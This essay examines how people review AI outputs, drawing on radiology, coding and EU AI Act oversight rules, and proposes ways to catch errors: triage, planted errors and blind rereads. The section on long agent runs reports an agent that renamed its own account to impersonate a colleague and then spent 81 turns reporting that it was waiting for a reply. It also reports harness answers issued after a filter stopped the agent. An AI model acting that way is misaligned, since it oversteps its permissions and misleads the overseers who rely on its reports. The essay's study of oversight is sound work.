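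Starting from an AI draft saves radiologists time. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, by Jonathan Huang and colleagues, tested a drafting model in live practice. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that documentation became 15.5% more efficient with no loss of accuracy. The saving was much larger in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, where the median time to produce a chest X-ray report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays.

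Twelve seconds may be enough time for a real review. In a different study of 18,680 chest X-rays, described in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, radiologists took an average of 13.1 seconds to read a normal image without AI and 10.8 seconds with it. Much of the 2 minutes may have been spent typing or dictating. Reading time alone cannot show whether the radiologist would have noticed something that the draft left out.

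Several studies found that quality rose when radiologists worked from AI drafts. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports average quality scores of 4.36 for junior radiologists who edited AI drafts and 4.12 for those who wrote their own reports. In another study in the review of AI and human interpretation, drafts raised radiologists' sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) from 84.3% to 90.8%, though the corresponding author worked for the AI's developer.

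Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports preliminary results from Aidoc, which makes an investigational system for drafting radiology reports. Specialists who did not know which reports had used the system scored more than 20,000 cases on a scale adapted from RADPEER. They found discrepancies likely to matter in 2.4% of CT reports written with the system and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. Peer review usually finds only a fraction of errors, so the true rates are probably higher in both groups. The comparison is fair only if the two groups of cases were equally difficult and reviewers were equally likely to notice errors in both kinds of report.

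These averages do not show what happens to a draft's mistakes. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans, sometimes starting from a standard template and sometimes from a simulated AI draft. The drafts for half of the scans contained one to three deliberate errors. The median reporting time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 seconds with a draft. The final reports contained an average of 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template and 0.27 with a draft, a difference that could be due to chance.

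About 15 of the 30 reports that began as drafts would have started with at least one planted error, yet the finished 30 contained only about eight clinically significant errors in all. The readers must have removed many of the planted errors, unless most were too minor to count. With three readers, this is encouraging but weak evidence. (Several of the researchers worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.)

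Two details limit how far the result applies to other text. The software highlighted every abnormality mentioned in the draft, whether or not it was real, which helps a reader check for invented findings but not for missing ones. The standard template already described a normal chest, so an abnormality overlooked by a reader in the template group would stay in the report as "normal". Both groups were therefore editing an answer they had been given, and the experiment does not compare editing with writing from scratch.

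### Which differences help a reviewer

The main advantage of reviewing code is that reviewers can run tests. Reviewers of text can sometimes do something similar, such as open a source or redo a sum. How much this helps depends on how much effort the check takes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. The idea fits the results, but none of the trials tested it.

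Fluent writing could worsen review by making an answer sound more certain than it should. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no direct test of it. Unlike a box drawn on an X-ray, an AI-written argument also gives reasons to accept it, and a reviewer who only follows those reasons may never consider what they leave out.

A reviewer's chance of catching an AI's mistakes also depends on whether people make the same mistakes. CAD tended to miss the same cancers as radiologists, but general-purpose AI has a more uneven pattern of errors. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. Some of these mistakes should be easy for a person to see, which gives human review a better chance. But a reviewer who has just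 watched an AI solve the hard part of a problem may not check the easy part.

A reviewer who is worse at the task than the AI can still catch errors, but can also introduce them. If an AI gets 95 of 100 tasks right and a reviewer fixes 39% of its errors, the rate in the coding experiment, the reviewer corrects about two of the five wrong answers. The review does more harm than good if the reviewer also breaks more than two of the 95 correct answers. This risk is smaller when an objection leads to a test or a second opinion instead of an immediate change.

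Often nobody finds out which AI answers were wrong. In radiology, a biopsy or a later scan eventually settles many cases, but a business plan or a summary that nobody reads closely again may never get such a check. Even in medicine, individual users can fail to notice that a system works badly. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected only a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall accuracy.

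### Long runs by AI agents

In one experiment, radiologists searched about a quarter of the volume of a CT scan. Reviewing an agent's work has no fixed limit like a scan's volume, because the reviewer may have to consider the agent's plan, its sources, every action it took and things it should have done but didn't.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had the AI model Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents and trace each failure to its original error. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading the log would therefore often have had a chance to catch the error. But the study included only failed runs, so it does not show how often similar evidence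 appears in successful ones, where it would be a false alarm.

A long log may contain only a few important steps. In one run, an agent in a simulated company needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who checked those two changes would have found the problem much faster than one who read from the beginning, although a list of changes would not show a step that the agent had left out.

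A reviewer who sees only the final answer may also get no sign that the work was cut off. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search, so the finding does not depend on Claude's judgement.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

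Relying on AI could gradually weaken the skill reviewers need when the AI is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In one randomised trial described by Sánchez, the software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

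In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in a smaller share of patients when they worked without the software, after it had become part of their routine, than they had before it arrived. In the three months before its arrival, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 patients examined without it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

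Sánchez points out that a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as seasonal variation or a change in the kinds of patients. A change in patients is a particular concern here because, once the software was available, doctors may have used it for those they thought most likely to have adenomas, leaving a lower-risk group to be examined without it. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients hardly changed the result, but the researchers could not adjust for reasons that nobody wrote down. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last. Even if the fall was real, doctors might have made less effort when the software was off, rather than lost their ability to recognise adenomas.

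A hospital that always uses the software could still find more adenomas overall than one that never does. The loss of skill would matter for the growths that the software misses, which are also the cases that have to justify human review. The study provides no evidence about people who learn a job with AI from the start and may never build up the skill.

There is no comparable measurement for programmers. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their experiment, and one interviewee said that their own coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. If this is common, it would weaken review, because Python skill helped people find the silent defects and experience with AI agents did not.

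## Designing human review of AI outputs, 2024–2026

### What European law requires

Most programmers and doctors decide for themselves how carefully to check an AI's work, but European law will soon set minimum conditions for some uses. The "high-risk" systems covered by the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The rule on human oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The developer must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

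Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when an AI's advice contained planted errors. Article 14 of the AI Act also sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, objects that the Act focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how many outputs a reviewer must approve per hour.

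When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person caught 40% of false matches and their errors were independent, 36% would get past both, compared with 60% past one. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because two people tend to miss the same difficult cases. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, border and asylum work where they consider a second check disproportionate.

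None of these duties applies yet. The first were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The 2028 date covers medical devices, according to the National Law Review, and therefore much of the AI that radiologists use.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer whose objections nobody acts on lacks power, and one who is too tired to concentrate lacks control over their own actions. Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well but barely addresses intentions.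 Peer review in radiology shows why intentions matter, since colleagues who could have criticised a report often chose not to.

The four conditions help identify a review that is bound to fail, but they do not predict how many errors a reviewer will catch. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, come closer by treating oversight as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. In their account, the evidence must be available to the reviewer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. Suppose an AI-written report gives a false sales figure. If the reviewer does not have the accounts, paying closer attention to the report will not help. If the accounts are attached but the reviewer never opens them, a better layout might help. A reviewer who sees both figures but assumes they cover different years needs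 to know more about the business.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish reviewing single outputs from monitoring a system over many cases. In their example, a radiologist corrects the AI's reading of one patient's head scan, while a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across patients. Hospitals that used the faulty sepsis model reviewed single outputs but did not monitor the system enough. The researchers applied their framework to four uses of AI, including hiring, where they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. They did not test whether organisations that follow the framework catch more errors.

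### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers could form their own judgement before they see the AI's output, so that the output cannot anchor it. Pesapane found little benefit from this order in an experiment with mammograms when readers could still change their answers. A stronger argument for the order is that it leaves a record of the reviewer's first judgement.

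*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* compared radiologists' diagnoses with and without support from DeepSeek-R1, a language model, in 500 cases. The diagnosis changed in 128 cases, correctly in 104 and wrongly in 24. If the 24 had all been right before, accuracy rose from 77% to 93%. A hospital would need to keep both diagnoses for each case to identify the 24 and look for what they had in common.

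Writing a full answer before seeing the AI's often takes too long when the output is a long report or a program. A reviewer could instead spend a few minutes writing down what a correct answer must contain, or how it is most likely to go wrong, before opening the AI's version. This might help reviewers notice omissions and think of the right test. Most people who missed a defect in the coding experiment had not thought of the right test. This suggestion is a guess based on how those reviews failed, and it needs its own trial.

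An easier way to encourage independent thought is to make people wait before they decide. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment suggesting that people are less anchored by an AI's answer if they have to think about the case for some time before deciding, although they like the system less. People may not use the delay to think, however, and making them wait before answering did not reduce the prevalence effect in visual search.

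### Using AI for a second look

A person can also do the work first, and an AI can then check for what they missed. The person searches without help and gets a warning only when the AI's result differs from theirs. The best evidence comes from the German screening programme, where warnings that appeared after a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

*Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind for chest X-rays. It compares the abnormalities a radiologist has marked with those an AI detects, and shows the radiologist only the ones they didn't mark. To test it, the researchers deleted the mark for one abnormality in about 30% of the abnormal images, as if a radiologist had missed it. The system found 78% of these abnormalities, and 44% of its flags were correct.

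Both numbers would probably be lower in a hospital. Half of the test images were abnormal, so roughly 15% contained a deleted abnormality. If radiologists missed something on only 3% of images, and the system raised false flags as often as it did in the test, about 14% of its flags would be correct. The researchers also chose the deletions at random, whereas radiologists mostly miss the abnormalities that are hard to see, and an AI may find those hard too. (The overlap is not complete. An earlier system, described in *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, detected seven of the eight lung nodules or masses that radiologists had missed in one set of images.)

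An AI's failure to flag a problem can lead a reviewer to withdraw a correct finding. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* includes a case in which a physician correctly reported a cancer, then withdrew the finding because the software had not detected it. A simple rule would prevent this. Reviewers could add objections based on the AI's flags, but could not remove an objection just because the AI had not flagged it.

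### How often the AI should raise an alarm

An AI that marks possible errors for a reviewer needs a threshold for how suspicious an output must be before it gets a mark. People reading medical images missed more cancers when computer-aided detection (CAD) or a newer AI had marked nothing. This is a reason to set the threshold low so that fewer errors go unmarked, although doing so produces more false alarms.

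In an invented example, a checking program with a d′ of 2 screens 10,000 AI outputs, 200 of which are wrong. The number of false alarms comes from the d′ formula.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked | 160 | 190 |
| Errors left unmarked | 40 | 10 |
| Sound outputs marked | about 1,210 | about 3,540 |
| Marks that are correct | 12% | 5% |

If a reviewer catches 60% of marked errors and 20% of unmarked ones, the higher threshold leads to 96 + 8 = 104 catches and the lower one to 114 + 2 = 116. But at the lower threshold, a reviewer sees 19 false marks for every correct one and may start to dismiss marks, as radiologists did with CAD. If the catch rate for marked errors falls below 54% as a result, the lower threshold leads to fewer catches than the higher one. A team therefore has to try both settings on its own reviewers, because the program's accuracy alone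 doesn't determine which threshold is better.

### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence score is meant to help reviewers rely on the AI where it is reliable and on themselves elsewhere. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a test of this idea presented in early December 2026. The software sorted mammograms into three groups: those where a positive AI result was reliable, those where a negative one was, and uncertain cases, where it advised radiologists to trust their own assessment. Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with an ordinary AI and 95% with the three groups. (The article's summary gives 93% for the last figure.)

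That is a very large gain, but there are reasons to wait for the full paper. Specificity and the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly, which is odd given such a rise in sensitivity and suggests the study was small. The test set was also very different from ordinary screening. About a third of the cases that unaided readers judged negative were cancer, compared with well under 1% in screening.

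Sterz and colleagues describe a different use of uncertainty, called conformal prediction. The AI gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system accepts it automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate. The method suits a diagnosis chosen from a list much better than an essay, and the chosen probability holds only on average, for cases like those used to set up the method.

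If the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence, labeling that answer reliable could make the reviewer less likely to catch the mistake than showing no label. Every version of this remedy has this problem, so a team should check how often the AI's most confident answers are wrong before showing confidence scores to reviewers.

### Who gets to see a disagreement

A reviewer who overrides an AI may have to defend that decision later. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether this affects what radiologists decide. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a CT scan. They had no AI the first time. In the other three sessions, they saw results from an invented AI, which was wrong on 12 of the images. The researchers told them beforehand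 that the AI's results would be deleted in one of these sessions and kept on file in the other two. In the last session, the AI also drew a box around anything it labeled abnormal.

| | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly called the image normal | Needless CT scans when the AI wrongly called it abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
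| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results clearly misled the radiologists in every AI session, but the effect of keeping the results on file is much less certain. The analysis covers five radiologists, and the AI wrongly called only four cancers normal and eight healthy images abnormal. The difference between "kept" and "deleted" is therefore about one of 20 readings for the cancers, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and two of 40 for the needless scans (p = 0.03). The radiologists also knew that no patient or court would see their answers, so a real record might affect them more.

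Boxes appeared to help radiologists find cancers that the AI had missed, which is puzzling because the AI drew no boxes on images it called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so familiarity with the images could also explain the improvement.

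Bernstein's group later studied the legal risk itself. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about an invented lawsuit. A radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, although an AI had correctly flagged the scan, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

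The second figure was nearly the same as when the radiologist had no AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Reading first therefore seems to remove most of the extra blame for overruling an AI that turns out to be right. However, the participants answered an online questionnaire about a brief scenario, without hearing evidence or deliberating as a jury would. The study also did not test a case in which the AI also missed the bleeding.

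In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then undergo needless tests. Sterz and colleagues raise a similar concern about the workplace, where an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output through to avoid explaining the decision.

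Organisations still need a log of overrides to find out whether their reviewers improve the AI's outputs or make them worse. Asking for a reason only when reviewers override the AI can pressure them to agree with it. Organisations could reduce that pressure by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals. Keeping the log out of individual performance reviews, as peer learning in radiology does, would probably help too.

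### How to spend 1,000 hours

Most of these remedies take time, so an organisation has to choose between reviewing every output quickly and reviewing fewer carefully. Suppose an AI has produced 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers have 1,000 hours. They can check an output with the AI's answer visible, which takes 6 minutes and catches 40% of errors. Or they can redo the task without seeing the answer and then compare the two, which takes 30 minutes and catches 70%. These figures are invented, although the 40% is close to the share of hidden defects that people fixed in the coding experiment.

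| Method | Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every answer | 10,000 | 200 | 80 |
| Redo a random 2,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 28 |
| Redo the 2,000 most suspicious | 2,000 | 120 | 84 |

Redoing tasks at random is a poor way to catch errors, because four-fifths of them are in outputs that nobody opens. The last row assumes that some method of triage, such as a confidence score, can pick 2,000 outputs that contain 60% of the errors. The careful method then comes out slightly ahead. It breaks even when the selected outputs contain a share *s* of the errors such that

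200 × *s* × 0.7 = 80,

which gives *s* = 57%. If reviewers who see the answer caught 50% of errors instead of 40%, triage would have to find 71% of them.

Mixing the two methods does not help much here. If a team redid some of the suspicious outputs and quickly checked as many of the others as time allowed, the total would always fall between 80 and 84.

It is hard to know whether triage can reach 57%. Breast-screening software gives its highest score to about nine in ten of the cancers found, but it is looking for cancer, whereas a team reviewing an AI has to find the AI's own mistakes. Any triage based on confidence will tend to miss the confident ones. The outputs left out may also contain a kind of error that nobody knows about. It therefore makes sense to redo a small random sample as well, because only that part of the scheme can show what the triage is missing, even though it catches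 few errors for the time it takes.

Checking everything is also hard on reviewers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The study did not establish which approach catches the most errors, and its time limit made a full check almost impossible.

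### Settling disagreements

When reviewers redo a task and get a different answer from the AI, the reviewers are sometimes the ones who are wrong. In the triage example, 1,880 of the 2,000 suspicious outputs are sound. If the reviewers get 5% of these wrong, they will raise 94 mistaken objections alongside the 84 correct ones. Resolving all 178 disagreements would take another 89 hours at 30 minutes each.

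Adding a third reviewer to settle disputes can reduce false alarms, and English breast screening shows that a programme can do this while still finding more cancers than a single reader would. But a third reviewer can also dismiss correct objections. If one in five of the 84 were dismissed, 67 would remain, fewer than a quick check of everything would have caught, though the quick check would also produce disputed objections. In the London study, arbitrators dismissed about three-quarters of the AI's flags for cancers that appeared later.

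Those arbitrators had little evidence besides the same images. Where possible, a third reviewer should get new evidence, such as a test of the disputed line of code or the original source of a disputed claim. Hiding which answer came from the AI might also help, since Swedish radiologists demanded more of an AI's flag than of a colleague's. Nobody has shown that hiding the source improves decisions, but it would be easy to try.

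### Planting errors to estimate what reviewers miss

Reviewers can count the errors they catch but not those they miss. Airport security services face the same problem, and some deal with it by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a screener does not respond, the machine reveals the fake. A team can do the same by adding known errors to some AI outputs before review.

Suppose that the team checking all 10,000 outputs plants 50 errors and the reviewers catch 20 of them, or 40%. They also catch 80 real errors. If they are equally good at catching both kinds, the number of real errors is about

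80 / 0.4 = 200,

so they have missed about 120. With only 50 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 28% to 54%, which corresponds to a total of between 150 and 290 real errors.

The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones, and they are often easier. A person who plants an error usually changes something definite in a correct answer, such as a date or a sign. An AI's own errors may fit in better with the surrounding text. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the team will calculate a total of 133 errors and believe it missed 53, when it really missed 120.

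To show that an AI could mislead radiologists, Bernstein and colleagues had to put its mistakes on cases that radiologists would probably have got right alone, so the planted mistakes were not a fair sample of those a real system makes. They think this made them underestimate the AI's effect, because radiologists are presumably harder to mislead on such cases. It could also have made them overestimate the effect, because a reader who misses only 3% of the cancers without AI has much more room to get worse than one who already misses half.

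Real errors from the AI's past work are a better source, but a team only has the ones that somebody noticed. The most representative set would come from a random sample of tasks that people have redone without seeing the AI's output, though they will have missed some errors too. Reporting the catch rate separately for each kind of error also helps, because an average of 40% could mean that reviewers catch nearly all the wrong dates and almost none of the missing warnings.

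Planted errors measure how well reviewers detect errors and may also improve their detection, as planted targets did in visual search. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who meet a system's errors in training become better at identifying them later. But reviewers may learn to look for the planted kind of error and neglect others. The team also has to keep a reliable list of the planted errors so that it can remove them all before anyone uses the outputs.

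### Checking again after an update

An update can change which errors an AI makes, so a catch rate measured on the old version may not hold for the new one. In the Norwegian screening data, for example, the newer software scored fewer cancers below 10, but those cancers may have been harder to see.

European law will cover some of this. Under the amended Act, high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission must publish guidance by September 2027 on how developers should monitor their systems after release. Many updates will probably not count as significant changes, and an organisation that wants to know whether an update has affected its reviewers will have to run its own tests.

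Such a test takes a lot of work. Suppose a team redoes 500 random outputs blind after each update, which takes 250 hours at 30 minutes each. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the reviewers catch 70% of the errors, they will find about seven. If an update has doubled the error rate, they will find about 14. A team that investigates whenever it finds 12 or more errors will do so needlessly after about one in 20 updates that leave the error rate unchanged, and will miss a doubling about a quarter of the time.

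Rerunning a fixed set of tasks with known answers takes much less effort, because a person has to work out the right answers only once. It can quickly show that a new version fails at something the old one did well. But a fixed set contains only the kinds of task somebody thought to include, and it tests the AI but not the reviewers. To find out whether reviewers can still catch the AI's mistakes, the team has to plant fresh errors taken from the new version's own work.
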